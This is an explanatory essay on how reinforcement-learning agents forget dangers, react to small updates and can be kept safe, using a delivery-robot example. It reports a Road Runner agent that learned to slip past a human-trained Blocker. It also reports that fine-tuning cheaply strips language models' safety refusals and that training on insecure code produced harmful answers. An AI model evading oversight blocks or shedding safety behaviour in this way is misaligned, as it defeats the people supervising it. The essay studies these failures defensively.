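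The procedure is expensive because each decision requires many trial updates and rollouts. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, propose a cheaper method for PPO. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. They replace its single prediction with a distribution of possible returns, Z, and calculate the *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy the tails of the distribution are:

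Kurt(Z) = E[(Z − E[Z])⁴] / σ⁴

PPO reinforces actions according to an estimate of how much better each one turned out than expected. The new method lowers that estimate in proportion to the kurtosis, which discourages the policy from entering states where extreme results are likely. The table shows the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | PPO | PPO with rejection of risky updates | PPO with the kurtosis penalty |
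|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Walker2D and Hopper but increased it by 56% in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the ordinary critic's predictions follow the actual returns. Their correlation was 0.74 in HalfCheetah, where PPO was already relatively stable for the task, and between 0.20 and 0.50 elsewhere.

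The explanation is plausible, but only one task had a high correlation. Hopper and Ant had almost the same correlation (0.50 and 0.49), yet the spread fell by 75% in one and 27% in the other. A vendor who adopts either method should therefore measure its effect on the robot's own task. A buyer worried about failures should also ask for the left-tail probability or CVaR.

### Which checkpoint should the vendor deploy?

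Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying the policy from the end of a run. Deep Q-learning provides another reason to be careful. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one update changes the *greedy action*, the action with the highest value according to the network. On Atari games, a typical update changed it in about 10% of states, or about a million times per state over ten million updates.

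Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the algorithm, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured answer was one. The changes also continued after performance levelled off. In Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

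Schaul and colleagues call this *policy churn*. They found that most of the changes weren't just switches between actions with the same effect. Churn was lower when the network rated the best action well above the second best. In one set of tests, the only change to the learning setup that dramatically reduced churn was replacing deep learning with a linear method. In a deep network, an update based on a few records changes weights that the network also uses in many other situations.

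Two neighbouring checkpoints can earn the same average return but choose different actions in many states. If a delivery robot's network gives "go" and "wait" almost the same value at the kerb, one update could reverse its choice. If that situation is rare, the average return might barely change, even if a catastrophic action has become more likely. Tests of one checkpoint are therefore not tests of the next, which may be the one the vendor ships.

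Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint creates the same bias as choosing the best of ten runs, because part of that checkpoint's lead is probably luck. The checkpoint may also be fragile. Suppose the third checkpoint in the example, with a return of 95, still earns 95 after 90 of 100 trial updates but only 40 after the other ten, so its CVaR at 10% is 40. If the last checkpoint earns between 88 and 92 after every trial update, its CVaR is at least 88. By choosing the last checkpoint, the vendor loses 3 points of return but gets a policy much less sensitive to small updates.

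The vendor can select several checkpoints with good returns, compare their sensitivity, and run fresh tests on the one chosen. For a specific hazard such as the road crossing, the vendor should also search each candidate for failures, as Uesato and colleagues did with their 50 checkpoints. Neither comparison requires a smooth learning curve, because both examine the policies themselves.

The training curve is a much weaker way to detect fragility than running many trial updates from one checkpoint. Suppose every policy in the later part of a run has a left-tail probability of 5%, meaning that 5% of the possible updates from it are damaging. If the vendor tests ten widely spaced checkpoints, and each has an independent 5% chance of following a damaging update, there is about a 60% chance that none will show a collapse. A thousand trial updates from just one checkpoint would very probably reveal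 the problem.

### Does sensitivity to updates matter once training stops?

If the hopper with the curved gait works and its weights are frozen, the return it would get after another update doesn't affect how it behaves now. Sensitivity to updates matters for a frozen policy only if it predicts sensitivity to something that will happen in use, such as network compression, worn parts or a slippery road. It is directly relevant for a robot that keeps learning or one that the vendor trains further.

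Rahn and colleagues suggest that fragile policies may also perform badly when moved from simulation to the real world, but they did not test this. The best evidence comes from *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), which compares PPO trained with and without *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). At each step, SAM finds a small weight change that makes the policy perform worse, calculates the training update at those altered weights, and applies it to the original ones. This steers training towards *flat* regions, where policies with slightly different weights earn similar returns.

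One measure of sharpness, the curvature of the reward surface in its steepest direction, fell from 15,193 to 276 in HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 in Walker2d. Lee and Yoon then tested the finished policies in conditions that were not part of training.

| Test condition | PPO, before → after the change | PPO with SAM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy actions, HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
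| Noisy actions, Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Noisy actions, Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier, Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower, Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| Friction 12% lower, HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,562 → 6,539 |

The flatter policies' scores usually fell less, and the heavier torso hardly affected them. These changes resemble what a delivery robot might encounter, such as a heavy parcel or worn tyres. But the results come from simulations with five seeds, and the flatter policies also scored higher before anything changed. SAM may have made them more robust in some way that flatness doesn't capture. RARL, which trains the agent against an adversary, also scored only slightly lower with the heavier torso in Walker2d, dropping from 4,393 to 4,343.

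Lee and Yoon also offer a mathematical argument. A small change in the weights produces a small change in the action, so a policy that tolerates the first should tolerate the second. If the return is constant for all weight changes up to size E, they conclude that the policy tolerates action disturbances up to size Δ*, where

Δ* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

J describes how strongly the action responds to the weights. As written, the inequality sets only a maximum for the tolerated disturbance, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of robustness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the argument to language models, but its inequality also sets only a maximum. The experiments therefore support the link better than the formula does.

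Other work supports this less directly. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews findings that methods which reward a policy for acting more randomly tend to find flatter regions, and that their policies can tolerate some changes in the environment's dynamics. SAC is one of these methods, but it also produced the fragile hopper, so a policy needs to be checked whichever algorithm trained it.

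Results for compression are more mixed. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits, and *pruning* removes parts of the network. *QuaRL* (2019) found little difference in performance between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of trained policies, except with deep Q-learning, and a few compressed policies scored higher than the originals. *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024) found that the effect varied with the algorithm, task and method. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, a finished policy had a return of 978 before quantization and 1,005 or 910 afterward, depending on the method. Training a quantized policy gave a return of 288.

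Some agents are much less tolerant of changes to their networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, report that removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly destroyed a language-model agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They also prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently stable updates lead to a policy that is robust to small changes in the network. In this proof, "stable" means that updates also improve disturbed copies of the policy with high probability, which a smooth learning curve for the undisturbed policy does not establish. Their definition of robustness also compares each disturbed copy with the average disturbed copy, so a policy would count as robust even if every disturbance reduced its performance by the same large amount.

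Imitation, another way to transfer a policy to a new network, may not preserve stability. When Rahn and colleagues trained networks to copy TD3 policies, the copies' mean returns closely matched the originals'. But the correlation between the left-tail probabilities of original and copy was 0.98 for HalfCheetah and only 0.22 for Walker2d. A vendor who had measured the original's sensitivity would have to measure the copy's separately.

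A more direct test of whether fragility predicts problems after deployment would use many policies with similar returns, all trained with the same recipe. Researchers would measure how each policy responds to trial updates, freeze it, and then test it with compressed weights, worn parts or a changed surface. If the policies with high left-tail probabilities failed more often, buyers would have good reason to use the measure. Lee and Yoon's comparison of two training methods is weaker evidence because the methods may differ in other ways.

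The vendor can also disturb the frozen policy without training it further. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) adds random changes to a policy's weights and finds the size at which half of 64 altered copies can no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the threshold for failure. The main measure includes only checkpoints that solve the task, so a policy can't score well just because it had no performance to lose.

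When a change is known in advance, the vendor can best test the policy by making that change, such as running the compressed network or putting the robot on a wet road. Sensitivity to updates or random weight changes is more useful as a warning about conditions that nobody can reproduce in advance, but the evidence for using it that way is still limited.

### Smooth training can settle on a bad policy

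A robot that learns to stay in the depot may earn the same poor return at every checkpoint, so its drawdown and its spread over time are both zero. Even training that reaches high returns can produce a bad policy, because returns may rise smoothly under a faulty reward while the robot learns to force cyclists off the path.

Some instability helps the agent learn. Churn keeps changing the agent's preferred actions, so the agent tries actions it would otherwise ignore. In the Atari experiments, agents often learned well without any deliberate random actions. When Schaul and colleagues reduced churn by letting an older, less frequently updated network choose the actions, performance sometimes fell, and it collapsed in most games when they also removed the random actions.

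A vendor who optimises for a smooth training curve could get a robot that has explored too little. A collapse in simulation may do no lasting harm if the agent recovers and learns a better route. But a return of 92 after the collapse doesn't show that the agent recovered every skill it had when it earned 95. It may, for example, have made up the points by delivering faster while taking less care at the crossing.

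## Does an agent remember the dangers it learned to avoid?

A robot that stops having accidents also stops collecting examples of them. If training continues, the network may gradually forget what it learned from the accidents. The return can stay high while this happens, because the dangerous situations are now rare.

### How avoiding a danger erases the lesson

Suppose that early in training the delivery robot drives in front of a van and loses 500 points. The replay buffer stores a record of the collision, and training on that record lowers the network's estimate for "go" when a van is near. The robot learns to wait, and the collisions stop.

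From then on, the buffer fills with uneventful trips. If a trip takes ten minutes and the robot makes one decision a second, a buffer of a million steps holds about 1,700 trips, so the last collision drops out about 1,700 trips after it happened. Its influence on training is weak well before that. When the buffer still holds 20 collision records, a minibatch of 32 includes one only about once in 1,600 updates.

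Every update in between changes weights that the network also uses when a van is ahead. "Go" is usually the right action on footpaths and empty roads, and training on those situations can also raise the estimate for "go" in front of a van. Without collision records, no training lowers that estimate again. Once it exceeds the estimate for "wait", the robot drives into the road again, has another collision and relearns to wait from the new record.

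Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this cycle after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. They point out that an agent with a separate table entry for every state would not forget this way, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. A larger penalty for collisions doesn't solve the problem for a neural network, because the penalty is lost when the collision's record leaves the buffer. Keeping every record isn't enough either, because collisions make up a shrinking share of the data as safe trips accumulate.

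Algorithms such as PPO have no buffer and discard each batch of experience after using it, so examples of a danger leave the training data as soon as the agent starts to avoid it.

### A hill with a cliff at the top

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the cycle with a game they call Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at position s, between 0 and 1, and each move changes the position to

s′ = s + 0.01a + η

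Here a is +1 for a move to the right (uphill) and −1 for a move to the left, and η is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step is s, so it increases as the player climbs. If s goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off the hill, which is the catastrophe and ends the episode. Each episode starts with s between 0.25 and 0.75.

The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. Deep Q-learning quickly finds a good policy, but with continued training it ends up moving right everywhere. From the middle of the hill, the agent then falls after about 50 steps. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, deep Q-learning also kept failing at a constant rate.

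Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, keeps the memory of danger in a second network, the *fear model*. The fear model, F(s), estimates the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the program adds the last few states to a store of dangerous states and the earlier ones to a store of safe states. Because catastrophes are rare, the program can keep every dangerous state. It trains the fear model on batches drawn half from each store, so that dangerous states don't shrink to a negligible share of the training data.

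The main network still learns by deep Q-learning, but its target now includes a penalty:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The *fear factor* λ scales the penalty, and the formula assumes no discounting (γ = 1). In the earlier example of the robot at the kerb, the target for "go" was −1 + 5 = 4. If the fear model gives the next state a 30% chance of leading to a collision and λ is 40, the target becomes 4 − (40 × 0.3) = −8.

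Because the penalty covers states before the catastrophe, the agent can relearn to avoid the danger without going through another catastrophe. If the value estimates drift and the robot begins to edge towards the road, the fear model lowers the training targets for those first risky steps.

This works only if the fear radius is wide enough. Lipton and colleagues first tried Cart-Pole with a short radius and got inconsistent results. Some training runs survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model warned of danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better ones, it often produced intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a signal that it was getting into trouble. They widened the radius to 20 steps for the main experiment.

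With intrinsic fear, every Adventure Seeker agent stopped falling early in training, and the Cart-Pole agents far outperformed ordinary deep Q-learning. Results were less uniform in the Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the method earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to sacrifice lives for points.

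Intrinsic fear helped most in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Ordinary deep Q-learning scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. But the ordinary agent had little to forget because it had never scored, so this result shows faster learning rather than better memory. The best evidence for better memory comes from the two small tasks.

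An alternative is to replay the catastrophes more often, but when Lipton and colleagues tried this, it did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning. They conclude that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe. A likely reason is that replaying the fatal step corrects the agent's estimate for that step, when it may already be too late to turn back.

### What the fear penalty can cost

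A penalty for approaching danger could make an agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it can lose. They assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and that the fear model is accurate. Let π* be the best policy under the ordinary reward, and let ε be the largest share of time it spends in the danger zone. Let π̃ be the best policy under the reward with the fear penalty. If η is a policy's average reward per step, then

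η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose π* has to pay the fear penalty. It spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone and loses at most λ per step there, so its average after penalties is at least η(π*) − λε.
2. By definition, π̃ has the highest possible average after penalties, so its average is at least that high too.
3. Penalties only subtract, so the ordinary reward of π̃ is at least as high as its average after penalties.

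How much this guarantees depends on ε. With the fear factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, a policy that spends 0.1% of its time in danger gives a maximum loss of 0.04. At 2.5%, the maximum loss is 40 × 0.025 = 1. Average reward is always between 0 and 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing useful.

Adventure Seeker may be such a case. The reward increases with height, so the best policy stays near the top. With a discount factor of 0.99, I roughly calculate that the best position is about 0.05 below the edge, or five steps away. The fear radius was also five steps, so this policy could spend around half its time in the danger zone.

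The campus has a similar problem if the vendor labels the whole crossing as dangerous. A robot that spends 20 seconds of a six-minute trip on the crossing is there 5.6% of the time, however well it behaves. The vendor should label more specific situations, such as entering the road in front of a moving vehicle. The theorem also concerns the best possible policies, which deep Q-learning may not find.

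A second theorem allows for an imperfect fear model and shows that the loss from the model's mistakes shrinks as it gets more training examples. The proof limits the model's error rate to roughly 3,200 times a measure of its complexity, divided by the number of examples. For a complexity of 100, getting this limit below 100% takes more than about 320,000 examples, so the experiments are again better evidence than the formula.

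Intrinsic fear also requires the agent to experience some catastrophes. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) try to remove that requirement in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* by giving the agent a few example sequences that lead to danger, as a parent might warn a child. A network with an external memory compares the agent's recent experience with these examples and penalises the agent if they are similar. In a simulated street environment, the agent learned to avoid fatal situations without experiencing them first. Changing the threshold at which the fear response starts produced behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders, so this approach can also make an agent too timid.

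### The fatal action in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied whether human oversight could prevent an agent from causing any catastrophes while it learned. In the video game Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A person watched the first four and a half hours of training, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. They then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. It blocked every catastrophic action in Pong.

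A comparison agent received the penalty during training, but after an initial period nobody blocked its actions. The penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle slightly above zero.

The agent may have kept attempting catastrophic actions by chance, because this type of agent draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities, or because it had forgotten to avoid them. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophic action with the Blocker in place. They varied whether it drew actions at random or always took the most probable one. They also varied the *learning rate*, which determines how far each update moves the weights and leaves them unchanged when set to zero.

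| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random | 0 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0 | 0 |

While learning continued, removing the random choice made the attempts more than six times as frequent. They fell only when Saunders and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

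This is good evidence that continued updates caused the attempts, but weaker evidence for how they did so. The agent may have forgotten the danger because it no longer saw examples of it, as Saunders and colleagues believe, but the policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured could also make the probability of an action fluctuate. In either case, an agent that once learned to avoid a danger may not avoid it after a few thousand more updates.

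### What does freezing the policy solve?

Freezing a policy stops its weights from changing, just as setting the learning rate to zero would. The agent keeps whatever it had learned about the hazard by then, which may be very little. If a vendor froze the Pong agent when its probability of taking the catastrophic action in a given situation was 0.3, that probability would stay at 0.3 for as long as the agent was in service.

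Always taking the most probable action doesn't make this safe, because in each state the robot then either never takes the fatal action or takes it every time. Intrinsic fear doesn't help at this stage either, because the fear model influences the main network only through training. A rule against learning in service prevents new forgetting but doesn't restore what the robot has already forgotten.

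Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose a van approaches in low sun on one trip in 1,000, and the frozen policy drives in front of it 30% of the time. That averages three collisions in 10,000 trips, so the vendor needs about 10,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the vendor instead places the simulated robot at the kerb with a van approaching in low sun, nine trials are enough for that chance.

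### Putting the agent back in danger

A retention test checks whether the agent still avoids each hazard it met in training. The test needs a catalogue of hazards, which the vendor can build by saving the states that preceded each catastrophe. After training, the vendor starts the policy from those states in simulation and counts how often it responds safely.

Waiting for the hazards to come up naturally takes much longer. Early in the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the human overseer collected 120 examples in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

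Testing several checkpoints can also show whether the agent forgot the hazard or never learned it. Suppose the robot from the previous section, whose return collapsed and recovered, faces an approaching van 50 times at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 50 | 80 | 95 | 40 | 92 |
| Safe responses to the van, out of 50 | 20 | 45 | 49 | 30 | 38 |

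The final return is only 3 points below its peak, but safe responses have fallen from 49 to 38, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). A drawdown calculated from the second row would show this loss. The vendor could deploy the third checkpoint after fresh tests, or train the fifth on vans again. If safe responses had never risen above 20, the robot would never have learned the lesson and would need more experience with vans.

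The vendor should start tests at several points before a catastrophe because, as Cart-Pole showed, an agent may be unable to avoid it from five steps away but have plenty of options from 20. Uesato and colleagues found with their humanoid agent that exact replays of old accidents aren't enough, so the vendor should also vary the van's speed, the light and the robot's angle to the kerb.

If the policy gives a probability for each action, the vendor should record the probability of the fatal action. A rise from one in a billion to one in 1,000 would probably not cause a failure in 50 trials, but it would show that the policy had started to drift. The tests must also include ordinary deliveries, because a robot could respond safely to every van by never leaving the kerb.

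Even a good result covers only the hazards in the catalogue. If the robot fails and the vendor then trains it on the test situations, the next test needs new situations.

### Why a block can hide what the agent never learned

The Blocker in Pong worked for agents with different designs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. With the Blocker in place, this "catastrophe loving" agent also mastered the game without a single catastrophe. It had learned to seek out the danger instead of avoiding it, so only the Blocker prevented catastrophes.

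Even an agent without such a history may not learn from being blocked. Suppose a safety system changes the robot's "go" to "wait" whenever a van is close, but gives no penalty. If the training record lists the robot's choice as "go", the network learns that "go" leads to a short pause and then a successful delivery. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by penalising every blocked attempt, but their Pong agent kept attempting catastrophic actions.

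Their experiment with Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player, shows what can happen if the block has a gap. They treated every death on the first level as a catastrophe, but an agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the level. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until the agent had trained for 16 million frames. The agent then found that it could wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen without the Blocker reacting, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

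Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but the agent still had an incentive to find another gap in the Blocker.

A campus may reasonably buy a robot and its safety block as a single system if someone has tested them together and both stay in place. But the buyer should ask how many actions the block stopped, because a robot with no collisions may still have attempted thousands of unsafe actions. The vendor can also run the retention test in simulation with the block switched off, which shows what will happen if the block fails or an update removes it.

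### When the agent has to learn something new

A danger can disappear from the training data because the agent avoids it, or because the vendor starts training the agent on something else. *Continual reinforcement learning* studies agents that learn a series of tasks or adapt to changing conditions, and recent experiments in this field show that agents can quickly lose old skills.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught simulated cars to park in four types of space that differed only in angle. The cars trained on one type after another, with 500,000 steps for each. PPO lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the second task began. So did Drama, an algorithm that trains a policy in a learned model of the environment. SAC, which had a replay buffer of a million steps, kept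 the skill until about step 1.25 million.

By that point, about a quarter of SAC's buffer still came from perpendicular parking, so the skill began to fade before its examples were gone. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that small replay buffers lead to high and unstable forgetting in Q-learning. Because SAC's forgetting was delayed, a vendor who checked its perpendicular parking at step 1 million, when training on the second task had just ended, would have found the skill intact.

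When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three algorithms succeeded about as often as when they were trained on each task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity to learn all four tasks, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. Mixing works only if the vendor knows the future tasks or can still generate data for the old ones.

A common alternative is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Training then minimises

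L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σ wᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, wᵢ is an estimate of the weight's importance to the old task, and c sets how strongly the method protects old weights. In the parking experiment, the method helped PPO only slightly. With the best settings, the average change in performance on earlier tasks improved from −0.904 to −0.764.

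*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* concludes that no reinforcement learning method yet consistently balances learning new tasks with remembering old ones. Three versions of PPO designed for changing tasks each forgot more than ordinary PPO in over half of the settings. Evolution strategies had a significantly better balance than every reinforcement learning method in eight of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method beat the evolutionary methods in any setting. However, these scores measure return, so an agent can score well even if it has forgotten how to stay safe.

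Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the arm is penalized for tipping it. That rule stays the same for every task.

| Method | Success rate | Average total cost |
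|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 |

CPO, which builds a safety limit into each update, had a spike in violations when the task changed from the tap to the button, and another when the button task returned. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, because the first might only mean that the arm had not yet learned to handle the mug while reaching for a button. An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), also found that CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC, so a method designed for safety may forget more than one designed for changing tasks.

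EWC alone reduced PPO's forgetting of the tasks but did not reduce its cost. *Safe EWC*, which also subtracts five times the cost from the reward, avoided CPO's spikes but completed only 14% of tasks. The agent with the lowest cost hardly ever succeeded. The differences in cost are tentative, since each method had only five seeds and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its mean.

Coursey and colleagues suggest that future methods should explicitly retain safety constraints, for example by rehearsing safety-critical states. Replaying catastrophes did not work in Adventure Seeker, so this rehearsal should probably include the states leading up to an accident as well as the accident itself. For now, a campus whose robot is trained further should expect the vendor to repeat the retention test for every old hazard, even if the safety rules haven't changed.

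### Safety training that later training undoes

Language models can lose safety behaviour in a similar way. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. A customer may then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Those examples are often harmless but include no refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two leading models of the time, on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make the model obey removed most of its safeguards, and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used sets of instructions and answers also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may have forgotten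 its safety training in the harmless case, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or that being helpful may have conflicted with refusing.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless datasets, repeating each combination with five random seeds. They measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied between runs. In the most extreme case, copies of the same model fine-tuned on the same data fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests. A developer who fine-tunes and tests only once could therefore misjudge the damage.

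Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself causes the damage, whatever the content. They kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the human answers with the model's own, then fine-tuned the model on those. The model became much less harmful than it did after training on the human answers, and with one dataset its safety improved at first. This fits the forgetting explanation, since the model's own answers require little new learning and so should change the weights less. The result doesn't prove that explanation, because the human answers also differed in style and format.

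More recent work suggests several reasons safety training is so easy to undo. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises evidence that the training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. Other studies it reviews find that models tend to return to patterns from their much larger original training, or that the damage depends on how the new examples resemble the safety examples. Filters for toxic text can't solve this, because the damaging examples may look harmless.

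Some safety methods for language models also use a limited buffer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. The program finds the point where a chain of reasoning first becomes unsafe, saves everything up to that point and later trains the model to continue safely from there. When the buffer is full, the program discards the oldest examples. This keeps the training data close to the current model's mistakes, but once the model stops making one kind of mistake, it adds no new examples of it, and the buffer may eventually contain none. A developer could keep the discarded examples and test whether the final model still recovers from them.

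## What changes when the agent is a language model?

The vendor of a campus robot can train ten policies and compare them, but the developer of a large language model usually can't afford to. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools such as a web browser. Its policy chooses the next words, and when the model works as an agent, some of those words are commands that change files, send messages or spend money.

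Repeating even the last stage of training takes a lot of computation. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for reasoning tasks, trains a model with 4 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on mathematics problems. Each run used 32 GPUs for about 20 hours, or about 640 GPU-hours. Four methods in the main comparison got three runs each, and the other methods and most control experiments got one. The 29 runs without a failure needed to rule out a 10% failure rate would take about 18,600 GPU-hours, for one stage of training on a model less than a hundredth the size of the largest open ones.

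The developer of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time, typically has one full training run to examine, along with its checkpoints and some smaller trial runs.

### When the seed matters more than the reward

Small experiments show what a developer can miss by training once. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. Speaking is the right choice only about 13% of the time. Mendi and Bent tested whether a different reward would make the model's decision depend more on the reasoning it writes out beforehand.

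Mendi and Bent trained three models with each of two rewards, using a different seed each time. The first reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The second added 0.3 for a correct decision if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

To measure how much a finished model relied on its reasoning, the researchers made it decide again with only the first half of the reasoning, and then with neutral filler text instead. The filler was needed as a control because any disruption can change the decision, whatever the reasoning said. Before this training, the model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases with half its reasoning and in 40.3% with filler. The gap of 12.6 percentage points measures how much the content mattered. The table shows the same gap, in percentage points, after training.

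| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

With only seed 2, the bonus would have seemed to widen the gap by 18 points, while with only seed 3 it would have seemed to narrow the gap by almost 5. Among the three models trained without the bonus, the gap varied by up to 18 points, about three times the difference between the two averages, and one model had a negative gap.

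Each of the six gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.02 or less). But each test compared many decisions by a single model, so it could show that the model had a gap but not that the reward had caused it. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers who compare rewards should count training runs, not test conversations. A t-test on the six runs gives p ≈ 0.4, so the bonus may have helped or may have done nothing.

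Both rewards used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for language models. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and the program scores each answer against the group:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, A is 0 for each of them and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if all eight are wrong. Mendi and Bent say this is why reinforcement learning failed to improve the model's decisions. They increased the useful training signal by an estimated factor of five to ten, and performance levelled off at the same point.

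*DyJR* reports that a model's choices become much less random in the first steps of this kind of training, which should make unanimous groups more common. A run that settles early on a wrong action might then get no signal to abandon it, while another run settles on the right one. This could help explain why runs differ, although neither paper tests it. *DyJR* counters the loss of randomness by keeping recent successful answers from losing too much probability. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over three runs was 34.1%, compared with 29.8% for ordinary GRPO, but a higher average doesn't establish that the runs became more alike.

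### Harmful behaviour that appears with one seed

Seeds also affect a more serious problem called *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds, and then had it complete 240 sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

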